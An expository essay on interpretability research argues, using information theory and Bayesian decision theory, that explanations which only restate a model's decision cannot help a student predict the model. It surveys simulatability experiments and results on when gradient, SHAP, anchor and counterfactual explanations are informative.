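# Why restating a model's decision does not help a student predict the model

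## Explanations as help for predicting a model

Many machine-learning models reach their decisions through calculations too long for anyone to follow. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may multiply and add millions of numbers to classify one review. Researchers have therefore developed many methods for explaining models. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information that the model provides to its user. Different methods give different explanations for the same decision. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the words that seven popular methods pick out as most important when a model judges the sentiment of a text. The two most similar methods shared about half of their words, and some pairs overlapped barely more than random picks would.

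One way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps somebody else predict the model. The model is then the teacher, and the person or second model trying to predict it is the student. The teacher's decision is its final output on one input, such as "negative" or "admit". If the student can already see the decision, an explanation that merely restates it should be worthless by this standard. This point has turned out to matter a good deal for how researchers test explanations.

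### Predicting the model

Researchers use "simulatability" to mean how easily someone can predict a model. The word first had a stricter sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) described a model as simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A short decision tree meets this standard, but a deep one may not. This sense of the word doesn't involve a separate explanation, because the model is simple enough to serve as its own.

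Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed an experiment in which people see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output by any method they like. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, defined a model as simulatable, in the newer sense, when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. Later work has mostly used this definition.

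The student can be a human or a machine. Hase and Bansal's human students learned from 16 examples at a time, while Pruthi and colleagues could train machine students on thousands. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) uses large language models as students, which read the examples in their prompt. Machine students are cheaper than human ones and can work through more examples, but the result depends on the choice of machine, so Pruthi and colleagues advise averaging over several different kinds.

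The usual score is simulation accuracy, the share of new inputs on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's decision:

A = E[1{f_S(x) = f_T(x)}]

Here f_T(x) is the teacher's decision on input x, and f_S(x) is the student's prediction. The term 1{...} equals 1 when the two agree and 0 when they differ, and E takes the average over new inputs. The benefit of explanations is measured by comparing two students who differ only in whether they had them. Suppose a student who has seen only past decisions matches the teacher on 80 of 100 new inputs, and a student who has also seen explanations matches it on 86. The explanations raised agreement by six percentage points. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) liken this use of explanations to classroom scaffolding, the temporary support a teacher gives a pupil during learning. They state the assumption that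 good explanations should produce a better predictor of the teacher than bad explanations or none.

The formula does not use the true label, meaning the correct answer to the teacher's task. If the teacher calls a glowing review negative, the student is right to predict "negative". Doshi-Velez and Kim said that people should simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". This is easy to forget because a good teacher is usually correct. One teacher in the experiments of Pruthi and colleagues classified 93.5% of film reviews correctly. A student who could tell from each review whether the critic liked the film would reach a simulation accuracy of 93.5% without learning anything about that teacher.

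Experimenters deal with this by choosing the test items carefully. When Pruthi and colleagues tested human students, they picked reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them. Hase and Bansal balanced their test items similarly. Poché and colleagues point out that a student who always gives the true label on such a set has an expected score of only 0.5. To do better, the student has to know something about when this teacher is wrong, which is also what anyone relying on the model would most like to know.

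### The admissions letters

Pruthi and colleagues introduce their version of the test with graduate admissions. An applicant submits a file, x, and a committee decides whether to admit them. The committee does not publish its criterion, so a prospective applicant tries to guess it by studying the files and outcomes of earlier candidates. The committee is the teacher and the prospective applicant is the student.

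Suppose that each past outcome comes with a letter from the committee explaining it. If the letters are good, a student who reads them should predict the outcomes of future applications better than a student who had only the files and outcomes. The size of the improvement measures how useful the letters are.

Pruthi and colleagues write, however, that generic explanations and those that "simply encode the final decision" are unlikely to help, because "they provide no *additional* information". Their example is a letter beginning "We received far too many applications". They make the remark in passing, before defining simulation accuracy, and offer no further argument or proof. Lipton had made a similar point with the example of a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to send a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, she can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own.

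The remark runs together several ways in which a letter can fail:

- It can be generic. A letter that thanks every candidate and praises the strength of the field, in the same words whatever the outcome, does not distinguish one candidate from another.
- It can repeat the verdict: "We regret that we are unable to offer you a place."
- It can encode the verdict in another form. Imagine letters with identical wording that go out on blue paper to those admitted and on white paper to those rejected. Nothing in the text gives the outcome away, yet anyone who has seen a few dozen letters will know it from the envelope.

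The letter about too many applications fails in two of these ways. Its reason is generic, and it reveals the decision, since committees send such letters only to people they reject. The number of applications also couldn't be the real reason, because Pruthi and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that each decision depends on the candidate's own file and not on competition from other applicants.

A clerk following fixed instructions could write every one of the useless letters from the applicant's file and the committee's decision, without having met the committee. An explanation that is determined by the input and the decision alone is a restatement. The clerk could not reliably write "we admitted her because of her laboratory experience", because two committees might admit the same woman for different reasons.

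An explanation could in principle take any form. Pruthi and colleagues concede that one containing all of the teacher's parameters would let a student copy the teacher perfectly, so they restrict explanations to forms that people can understand. Two of these forms matter most here.

An attribution marks or scores the parts of the input that mattered to the decision. If the teacher judges a film review negative, an attribution might highlight "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". Subhash and colleagues describe an attribution as a list with one score for each part of the input, and note that the list alone does not provide a way to get from an input to an output. The student still has to work out what the highlighting implies for the next review.

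A rationale gives reasons in ordinary language, such as "The critic finds the acting poor and the story slow, so the review is negative." Some papers also call highlighted passages rationales.

Both written explanations and attributions can restate the model's decision. "This review is negative because it expresses a negative opinion" is phrased as a reason but only repeats the decision. Restatement is less obvious in attributions. Pruthi and colleagues describe one that highlights the first word of the text when the teacher's decision is 0 and the second word when it is 1, so a student could tell the decision from the position of the highlight. Researchers call this label leakage because the explanation gives away the decision that the student has to predict.

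### What the student gets to see

"Additional" raises the question of what the student had to begin with, and tests of simulatability differ on exactly that.

In the framework of Pruthi and colleagues, the student sees explanations only during training. Each training example consists of an input, the teacher's decision and an explanation, while at test time the student gets only new inputs. Hase and Bansal used a similar design with people. Their participants studied 16 examples with the model's decisions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while predicting. Poché and colleagues use this arrangement for language models. Their prompt includes explanations for the learning examples but not for the item to predict.

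In a second design, the student sees a new input with its explanation and must predict the model's decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed this design, which they named forward simulation, and it is still in use. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), people estimate a model's prediction from the attributes of a case and any explanation that comes with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a trained model as the student and adds explanations to both the training inputs and the unseen test inputs. Hase and Bansal also call their test forward simulation, but their participants never see an explanation of the item they are predicting.

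In counterfactual simulation, the student uses an explanation of the teacher's decision on one input to predict its decision on another. Hase and Bansal showed people a film review, its true label, the teacher's decision and an altered version of the review, and asked them to predict the teacher's decision on the altered version. In a second round, they added an explanation of the original decision. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the teacher had classed as positive. The altered version began "Mostly just bothers" and kept the mention of a funny moment. One explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as the words that favored a positive decision. The student sees all of this except the teacher's decision on the altered version, which was also positive.

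*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this kind of test for language models. The student sees the original input, output and explanation, then predicts the output on a modified input. Doshi-Velez and Kim described a slightly different test, in which the person says what change to the input would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal chose to supply the changes themselves because that is easier to do at scale than asking people to invent them.

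### Measuring what is additional

Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, gives "additional information" an exact meaning. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, begin from the idea that gaining information and losing uncertainty are the same thing. The unit is the bit, and one gains a bit each time one rules out half of the probability. An outcome with probability p therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The average over all outcomes is the entropy:

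H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because heads and tails each carry log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Three flips have 3 bits. A coin that lands heads three times out of four has about 0.81 bits, because the result is partly predictable. A coin with heads on both sides, an example from *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025), gives no information when someone flips it.

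Conditional entropy, H(X | Z), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average for someone who knows Z. Conditional mutual information is the further drop in uncertainty when that person also learns Y. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the standard definition:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z)

Suppose a friend flips a fair coin behind a screen and truthfully calls out the result. The call reduces the listener's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so it is worth 1 bit. Without the screen, the listener sees the coin land and has no uncertainty left before the call, so the same call is worth 0 bits.

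Prior knowledge can also make a message more informative, so one cannot judge a message's value from the message alone. *Anatomy of a Bit* (2011) considers two independent fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. On its own, the second coin gives 0 bits of information about the first. But it gives 1 bit to someone who already knows that the two coins match, because if the second lands heads, the first must be heads too.

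In the admissions story, the student is uncertain about the committee's rule and already has a file and its outcome when the letter arrives. The letter's additional information is I(rule; letter | file, outcome), the number of bits it provides about the rule to someone who knows the file and outcome. This number can be above zero for a letter that cites laboratory experience, because many rules would have admitted this candidate and only some of them would have done so for that reason. Pruthi and colleagues' remark amounts to the claim that the number is exactly zero for a letter that only encodes the outcome. The proof is short, but it needs premises that they do not state.

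## The argument, with a worked example

Any full version of the proof is a reconstruction, but it requires nothing more advanced than Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

### The derivation

Let F be the teacher, treated as a function from inputs to decisions. The student does not know F, but considers some functions more likely than others. The student then receives data D, a list of inputs with the teacher's decision on each: (x₁, F(x₁)), ..., (xₙ, F(xₙ)). The student also receives explanations E, one for each input.

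Suppose that every explanation is a restatement, perhaps with some added randomness that has nothing to do with the teacher. The admissions clerk might toss a coin to choose between "we regret" and "we are sorry". In symbols, each explanation is

e = g(x, F(x), N)

where g is the clerk's procedure and N is the result of the coin toss.

Now take any two teachers that both fit the data. They made the same decisions on the same inputs, so the clerk would have written the same letters for both, apart from the coin tosses, and the coin doesn't know which teacher is real. The probability of these letters, given the data, is therefore the same for every teacher f that fits:

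P(E | D, F = f) = P(E | D)

By Bayes' rule, the student's belief in f after reading the explanations is

P(F = f | D, E) = P(F = f | D) × P(E | D, F = f) / P(E | D)

The last two terms cancel, which leaves the belief that the student held before reading. This is true of every candidate, so the uncertainty about F does not change either:

I(F; E | D) = H(F | D) − H(F | D, E) = 0

The student's best accuracy depends only on these beliefs. Given a new input x, the student adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that would answer "admit", does the same for "reject", and predicts whichever has the larger total. No other method does better on average. Its accuracy is the average, over new inputs, of the larger total:

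A* = average over x of max_y P(F(x) = y | D)

Reading E changes none of the totals, so it can't change A*.

This holds even if the student doesn't know the clerk's procedure. With the letters on blue and white paper, a student who has the outcomes can work out that blue means admitted, but that teaches the student nothing about the committee's rule. The argument requires only that the office picked the colors without regard to the rule.

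This result is closely related to the data processing inequality in information theory, by which processing a signal, even randomly, cannot increase the information it carries about its source. A restatement is made by processing data the student already has, so it gives the student no new information about the model.

Every restatement is worth zero bits to this student, but other explanations can be too, because an explanation can include information beyond the decision and still leave the same functions possible.

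### A teacher that copies one digit

In this example, the teacher's input is a string of eight binary digits, and its decision is a copy of the digit at one fixed position. The student knows this but not which position it is. All eight positions are equally likely, so the student starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty.

Even without data, the student can do better than chance by guessing the more common digit in the input. If six of the eight digits are 1s, then six of the eight candidate teachers would output 1, so the guess "1" is right with probability 6/8. If the digits split evenly, either guess is right with probability 1/2. Averaged over all 256 possible inputs, this strategy is right with probability 163/256, or 63.7%.

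The student now learns that the input 10110010 produced the decision 1. The 1s in this string are in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the teacher must copy one of those. Four candidates remain, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the decision was therefore worth 1 bit. On a new input the student should go with the majority of the digits in those four positions. Those digits can take 16 combinations:

- In 2 of them all four digits agree, and the student is certain to be right.
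- In 8 they split three to one, and the student is right with probability 3/4.
- In 6 they split evenly, and the student is right with probability 1/2.

The average is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5) / 16 = 68.75%.

The student then receives the explanation "The answer is 1." All four remaining candidates output 1 on this input, so the same explanation would have accompanied any of them, and it does not eliminate any of them. A longer paraphrase, such as "the output is 1 because this input leads to an output of 1", also eliminates none.

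Suppose the explanation is "bit 4 decided it" instead. A teacher that copies bit 1, 3 or 7 would have given a different explanation, so the only remaining candidate is the teacher that copies bit 4, and the student can predict every future decision.

| What the student has | Candidates left | Uncertainty | Best accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 3 bits | 63.7% |
| The input and its decision | 4 | 2 bits | 68.75% |
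| The same, plus "the answer is 1" | 4 | 2 bits | 68.75% |
| The same, plus "bit 4 decided it" | 1 | 0 bits | 100% |

The next input might be 01010101, which has a 0 in positions 1, 3 and 7 and a 1 in position 4. A student with only the decision, or the decision and its restatement, should predict 0, because three of the four candidates would output 0. That is the best prediction available to this student, but it is wrong. The student who knows about position 4 correctly predicts 1.

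The student could also have identified the teacher from its decisions on two more well-chosen inputs. The decision on 10100000 separates positions 1 and 3 from positions 4 and 7, and the decision on 10010000 then shows which of the remaining two is correct. The sentence about bit 4 made both examples unnecessary, whereas a student given only the restatement would still need them.

"Bit 4 decided it" helps the student this much only because the student knows that the teacher uses the same position every time. If the teacher could switch positions between inputs, the sentence would explain one decision and reveal little about others. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) makes the general point that using explanations to favor some models over others requires an interpretation of how the explanations encode information about the model. People can supply that interpretation,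 or the student can learn it.

### Good explanations have a ceiling too

An explanation can't remove more uncertainty than the student has left:

I(F; E | D) ≤ H(F | D)

A student who has already worked out that the teacher copies position 4 gains nothing from hearing it. In the eight-digit example, the student can work this out quickly. Each of the seven wrong positions has a 1/2 chance of matching the teacher's answer on a random example, so after n examples an average of 7/2ⁿ wrong positions still fit. After ten examples, that average is less than 0.01.

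Good explanations should therefore help most when examples are scarce. One of the experiments by Pruthi and colleagues fits this pattern. The teachers were human experts who had labeled the sentiment of film reviews and highlighted the passages that supported their labels. When the highlighting guided the student model's attention during training, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews. With 1,200 reviews it rose only from 81.1% to 84.0%.

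The ceiling may also explain some failures. In the 2021 paper, Hase and Bansal built an artificial task in which a model that could look up past explanations scored above 95%, while models without explanations stayed below 65%. The same method brought no improvement on three existing datasets with human explanations. They suggest that a large language model may already know, or be able to infer, what people would explain to it. They also list several other conditions that those datasets might not have met, so the result doesn't show that the models had nothing left to learn.

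### Three premises

The proof that restatements are worthless rests on three premises:

1. The student already has the decision.
2. The explanation depends on the teacher only through the decision.
3. The student uses its data perfectly.

Take away the decision, and a restatement can be valuable. Suppose that the student sees an input X but not the teacher's decision Y, and then receives an explanation that restates Y. The explanation can't carry more information about the teacher than the decision does, so

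I(F; E | X) ≤ I(F; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, F) = H(Y | X)

H(Y | X, F) is zero because the teacher and the input together determine the decision. A restatement is therefore worth at most H(Y | X), the student's uncertainty about the decision given the input, and exactly that much if the student can tell the decision from it.

For the input 10110010, half of the eight positions hold a 1, so "the answer is 1" gives one bit to a student who has not seen the decision. For 00000000, the answer is certain to be 0, so the restatement gives no information. For 10000000, the answer has a 1/8 chance of being 1, which would identify the teacher and give 3 bits, and a 7/8 chance of being 0, which would eliminate one candidate and give 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits for this input and 0.90 bits across all 256 inputs.

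This matters when a test includes explanations of the items that the student must predict. A student who gets "the answer is 1" or "the answer is 0" with each new string can score 100% by copying, without knowing which position the teacher uses. Pruthi and colleagues withhold explanations at test time for this reason. They point out that genuine explanations, like trivial ones, can reveal the teacher's output, which makes it hard to tell good explanations from bad by the student's score.

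The argument assumes that the explanation depends on the teacher only through the decision. "Bit 4 decided it" helps the student because it violates this assumption. A bare verdict can violate it too. For example, if the committee states its verdict only in close cases, a student who hears a verdict can infer that the case was close.

The least realistic assumption is that the student is perfect. A perfect student keeps track of every function the teacher might be and updates the probability of each without error. This is easy with eight candidates but infeasible with all the functions that a large neural network could compute. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a 2020 paper on limited predictors, illustrates the problem with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans by Shannon's measure,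 but they are useless to someone who can't decrypt them.

The paper proposes a measure called V-information, where V is the family of predictors the receiver can use. *Data Checklist* (2024) writes it as I_V(X → Y), the information X provides about Y to predictors in that family. Decrypting a message can increase V-information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. As *Data Checklist* explains, a feature computed from the input adds no new information, but it can make existing information easier to use.

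A restatement could in principle do the same. It might draw a hurried reader's attention to a verdict buried on page nine of a file. It could also affect a neural network, because an extra training target can change what the network learns even if the target is redundant. Pruthi and colleagues trained some students to produce the teacher's explanation as well as its decision, and expected no benefit if the explanations contained no additional information. That is correct for an ideal student, but for real students it is a hypothesis that has to be tested by experiment.

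### Does the argument prove too much?

An explanation method is usually a program that takes a model and an input and produces something such as a heatmap that shades more important words darker. Someone might object that a heatmap is then just processed data too. If processed data can't teach the student anything, the argument would rule out good explanations as well as restatements.

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a theorem that seems to support this objection. They use statistical decision theory, in which an agent receives some information, chooses an action and gets a score that depends on the true state of the world. In one example, a physician decides whether a patient needs a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. The physician has the patient's features X, a model's prediction Ŷ and an explanation Z that highlights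 the features behind the prediction.

They define an explanation as a function of the features and the prediction. They then consider an ideal agent who knows how likely every combination of information and state is, updates by Bayes' rule and always takes the best action. Writing R for the average score of this agent, they prove that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation adds nothing to the ideal agent's score, however good the explanation method.

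Their proof uses a theorem that the mathematician David Blackwell published in the early 1950s. Blackwell compared two sources of information about an unknown state. One source is a "garbling" of the other if someone could produce its signals by processing the other's signals, perhaps with added noise, without looking at the state. A thermometer that rounds to the nearest ten degrees gives a garbling of the exact temperature. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the modern form of the theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

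- The second source is a garbling of the first.
- Any decision strategy that someone can carry out with the second source is also possible with the first.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with the first source, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever errors cost them.

Hullman and colleagues apply the theorem twice. Anyone with the explanation function can compute the explanation from the features and prediction, so the package with the explanation is a garbling of the package without it. The reverse is also true, because anyone can throw the explanation away. Each package is therefore at least as good as the other, so the two are equally good.

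The theorem also strengthens the case against restatements. Here the unknown state is the teacher itself. Data with restatements is a garbling of the data alone, so adding restatements can't improve the ideal student's result under any scoring rule. This holds whether the student has to state probabilities or loses more for a wrong "admit" than for a wrong "reject".

"Bit 4 decided it" can still be useful to the student, because the student and the ideal agent are uncertain about different things. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, describes the agent as one who "knows the true data-generating process". Such an agent knows how the model responds to each input but is uncertain about something in the outside world, such as whether the patient is ill. The student doesn't know how the model responds to each input.

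Suppose the agent knows that the model copies position 4. "Bit 4 decided it" is then the same sentence for every input, and the agent could have written it. Hullman and colleagues note that even the model's prediction has no value to their agent once it has the features. The student, by contrast, learned 1 bit from the decision and another 2 from the sentence about bit 4. The student could not have run the explanation method to produce that sentence, because the method requires the model.

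The same point in symbols is that a genuine explanation has the form

e = h(x, F)

where h can use everything about the teacher and not only its decision on x. For someone who already knows F, this is a function of the input alone, so it adds no information about the state of the world S:

I(S; E | X, F) = 0

The student needs information about F itself, and I(F; E | D) is positive whenever two teachers that both fit the data would have produced different explanations. Two such teachers can't produce different restatements. The objection therefore holds for readers who already know the teacher, but not for the student, who is trying to find out what the teacher is.

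Hullman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the unknown is a fact about a model. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments. A third model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human auditor and judged from a prompt and the generated text whether the model that wrote the text had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into simpler patterns, had marked as important. Describing one feature did not improve the auditor's accuracy, but describing five raised it by 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05). Features drawn from inside a model can in principle distinguish two models that wrote the same text. When they do, they are not a function of the input and output alone, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

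### What limited readers can gain

In the essay on decision theory, Hullman writes that an explanation can at most help people extract information already implicit in the model's inputs and outputs. This could still help people a lot if they would otherwise miss that information, and Hullman does not conclude that explanations are useless.

Hullman and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reader who might benefit from an explanation. One takes in only a blurred version of the features, and may find the explanation easier to use than the raw data. The other has the right beliefs but sometimes chooses the wrong action. This reader can check how well the highlighted features match their own understanding of the case to decide whether to trust the prediction. A reader who knows nothing about how features or predictions relate to the truth can't make this comparison, and would need to be told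 directly how likely the prediction is to be right.

To see what people gain in practice, they reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers made up the deceptive ones. A simple classifier labeled about 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for correct answers. The experiment did not test simulatability, because participants judged the reviews rather than predicting the classifier's output. But in one condition Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, so the experiment does show how people respond to an explanation with no content.

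In the reanalysis, a real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10, and showing two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive, raised it by 0.08. Random highlighting raised it by 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.10.

What these numbers mean depends on what the comparison group saw. If that group had seen only the reviews, the gains would include the benefit of learning the classifier's prediction. Hullman and colleagues define the gain as the difference between people who have the features, prediction and explanation and people who have the same information without the explanation. The original results agree with this definition. Lai and Tan reported the following accuracies:

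| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review and the prediction | 61.9% |
| The same, plus two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The same, plus a genuine heatmap | 72.5% |
| The review, the prediction and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Subtracting 61.9% from the two results with explanations gives gains of about 8 and 11 percentage points, close to those in the reanalysis. Subtracting 51.1% would give about 19 and 21. The comparison group had therefore seen the prediction, and the gain from random highlighting was in addition to any gain from seeing it.

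Random highlighting is noise, so it has no value to an ideal reader. Real participants seem to have gained from it mainly because it made them trust the classifier more. Lai and Tan found that they followed the classifier's prediction 73.4% of the time with random highlighting, significantly more often than with the prediction alone. More trust meant more accuracy on this task because people judging by themselves did about as well as a coin toss. Someone who followed 73.4% of the predictions without regard to whether they were right would have scored about 67%, which accounts for most of the rise from 61.9% to roughly 69%.

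Other results from the experiment support this reading. Participants who were falsely told that the classifier was only 50% accurate still made better judgments than those given no accuracy figure. The advantage disappeared when the message added that this meant being right 5 times out of 10. Anyone who had copied every prediction would have scored 87%, well above the average of any group. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), an earlier reanalysis, concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and machines do better together than either does alone, because the classifier was so much better than the people.

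Hullman and colleagues also reanalyzed an experiment on sentiment classification that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so trusting it more would not have helped much. The estimated gains from explanations ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Hullman and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, which offered little beyond what people had already used in their judgments.

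The random heatmap is also a better baseline for the genuine one than no heatmap, because both highlight words but only the genuine heatmap shows which words the classifier weighted most. People followed the prediction 78.7% of the time with the genuine heatmap, significantly more than the 73.4% with the random one, so the genuine heatmap's content did have some effect. But in the reanalysis, its estimated advantage in accuracy is only about 0.03 over random highlighting, compared with 0.10 over no highlighting.

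## Explanations that say more than the decision and still teach nothing

Restating the decision doesn't help an ideal student because it rules out no candidate teacher. An explanation that depends on more than the decision can rule out candidates that would have produced a different explanation, but these may be so similar to the remaining ones that the student's predictions don't change. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that several of the most popular explanation methods have this defect when the teacher could be an arbitrarily complicated function.

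### What an explanation rules out

Let 𝓕 be the class of functions that the student thinks the teacher might be, such as all decision trees. The teacher f makes a prediction f(x₀) on an input x₀, and the student receives an explanation e(f, x₀). Günther and colleagues define two sets:

𝓕_predict = {g in 𝓕 : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

𝓕_explain = {g in 𝓕 : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and e(g, x₀) = e(f, x₀)}

The first set contains every candidate that agrees with the prediction. The second contains only those members of the first that would have received the same explanation, so it is smaller or identical.

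An explanation is trivial if the two sets are identical and non-trivial if the second is smaller. For example, reporting the largest number in the input is trivial because that number is the same for every teacher.

An informative explanation has to do more than remove a function. Draw a random sample S of n inputs and list every combination of predictions that the functions in each set could make on it. Writing these lists as 𝓕_predict|S and 𝓕_explain|S, the explanation is informative if

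Pr(𝓕_explain|S ⊊ 𝓕_predict|S) > 0

To be informative, an explanation must have some chance of ruling out at least one combination of predictions on the sample. An uninformative explanation may eliminate infinitely many functions, but for each of them, a remaining function makes the same predictions on the sample. A method is "fully uninformative" for a class if its explanations are uninformative for every teacher in the class, at almost every input and for samples of any size.

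An explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the teacher's behavior only in a tiny region around x₀, so Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The first version of the paper, from 2025, used a stricter test based on how well each set of functions could fit random labels. Any explanation that fails the new test also fails the old one, so failing the new test is a stronger negative result.

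### Perfectly faithful and useless

The restatement appears in this framework as the "tautological explanation":

e(f, x) = f(x)

The functions that get this explanation are exactly those that agree with the prediction, so the explanation is trivial. Günther and colleagues call it "perfectly faithful" but "obviously useless".

Faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation reflect what the model does, is one of the most common standards for explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) splits it into two measurable properties. One is consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation also have the same decision. The tautological explanation teaches the student nothing, yet it has a perfect consistency of 1, because two inputs with the explanation "the answer is 1" both have the answer 1. In the eight-digit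 example, "bit 4 decided it" identifies the teacher but scores only 0.5, because it accompanies every input and half of those inputs have a 1 in position 4.

This happens because consistency measures how well someone could recover the decision from the explanation alone. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that it equals the accuracy of a reader who sees only the explanation and guesses each decision as often as it occurs with that explanation. A high score can therefore come from either a good explanation or label leakage.

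The other property, sufficiency, is harder for a restatement to satisfy. If "contains a zebra" explains why a model classed one photograph as savannah, then the model should also class every other photograph containing a zebra as savannah. Testing this requires checking whether the explanation applies to an input without looking at the model's decision. "The answer is 1" can't be checked this way, so it has no sufficiency score. An explanation that highlights every word of a text can be checked, but it applies only to identical texts, and a model that classifies by the words alone gives those the same decision. The explanation therefore scores 1 on both properties, even though it depends only on the input and contains nothing about the model.

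Dasgupta and colleagues included this method in an experiment on film reviews, where its estimated scores were 0. Highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model scored 0.69 for consistency and 0.71 for sufficiency. An explanation adds to the estimated scores only if it occurs more than once, and no two reviews were the same. The empty explanation therefore scored 0 because it could not be verified, not because it was empty.

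Faithfulness is still worth requiring, since an explanation unrelated to the teacher can't teach a student anything about it. But measuring faithfulness doesn't show whether the student has learned anything new.

### One slope, three kinds of teacher

The gradient of a function measures how the output would respond to a very small change in each part of the input. Many attribution methods use it in some form. Whether the gradient helps the student depends on what the teacher could be.

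Suppose first that the student knows the teacher is a linear function of one number. The teacher outputs 7 when the input is 2, and the explanation gives the gradient, which is 3. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, but only f(x) = 3x + 1 has that slope. The explanation is informative because it lets the student predict the teacher's output for any input.

Suppose the teacher is a shallow decision tree that scores loan applications. A tree's output changes only where the input crosses a threshold, so the gradient is almost always zero. For an applicant with an income of $41,250, a gradient of zero rules out trees that split at exactly $41,250, because they have no gradient there. The explanation is therefore non-trivial, but each tree it excludes has a near-twin that splits at $41,249.99 and treats everyone in the sample the same way, unless somebody's income falls between the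 two thresholds. Moving the twin's threshold closer to $41,250 can always avoid this, so the explanation is uninformative.

In the third case the teacher is almost linear. It stays within a tiny distance ε of a straight line but may have small wiggles. Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is fully uninformative even for this class.

To see why, return to the teacher with an output of 7 and a slope of 3 at x = 2. The falling line g(x) = −3x + 13 also passes through that point, but its slope is wrong, so the explanation eliminates it. Now add a small ripple:

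−3x + 13 + 0.001 × sin(6000(x − 2))

The ripple is never higher than 0.001, but at x = 2 it adds 6 to the slope, changing it from −3 to 3. If the ripple fades out before the nearest sample point, the new function has the right prediction and slope but still makes all of the falling line's predictions on the sample, so the student can rule out the falling line without ruling out those predictions.

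The same trick works for any candidate and any finite sample. It works even for differentiable functions with a limit on their steepness, because the slope can still change arbitrarily fast. Limiting how fast the slope changes prevents this by ruling out ripples that are steep at one point and flat nearby. For example, if the slope can change by at most 2 for each unit of x, a teacher with an output of 7 and a slope of 3 at x = 2 must output between 8.25 and 8.75 at x = 2.5.

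The provider can also supply the missing guarantee along with the explanation. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative for functions of limited steepness if it comes with a radius and a bound on how fast the gradient changes within that radius.

An explanation teaches nothing to a student who already knows its content. For example, if a student knows that the teacher is a line with slope 3, telling them the gradient adds no information.

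### SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations

Günther and colleagues apply the same analysis to three other kinds of explanation. SHAP, a method based on game theory, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the input's features. An anchor is a rule that covers the input, together with its precision, the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same decision. For example, 95% of applicants with an income below $30,000 and debts above $10,000 might be rejected. A counterfactual explanation is another input that gets a different decision. It is "strong" if it is the closest such input and "weak" if it may not be.

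The results assume that the data can fall anywhere in the input space:

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even of limited steepness; all polynomials | Functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with imperfect precision | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
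| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known limit on steepness, if the student also gets the score at the counterfactual |
| Strong counterfactual | | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

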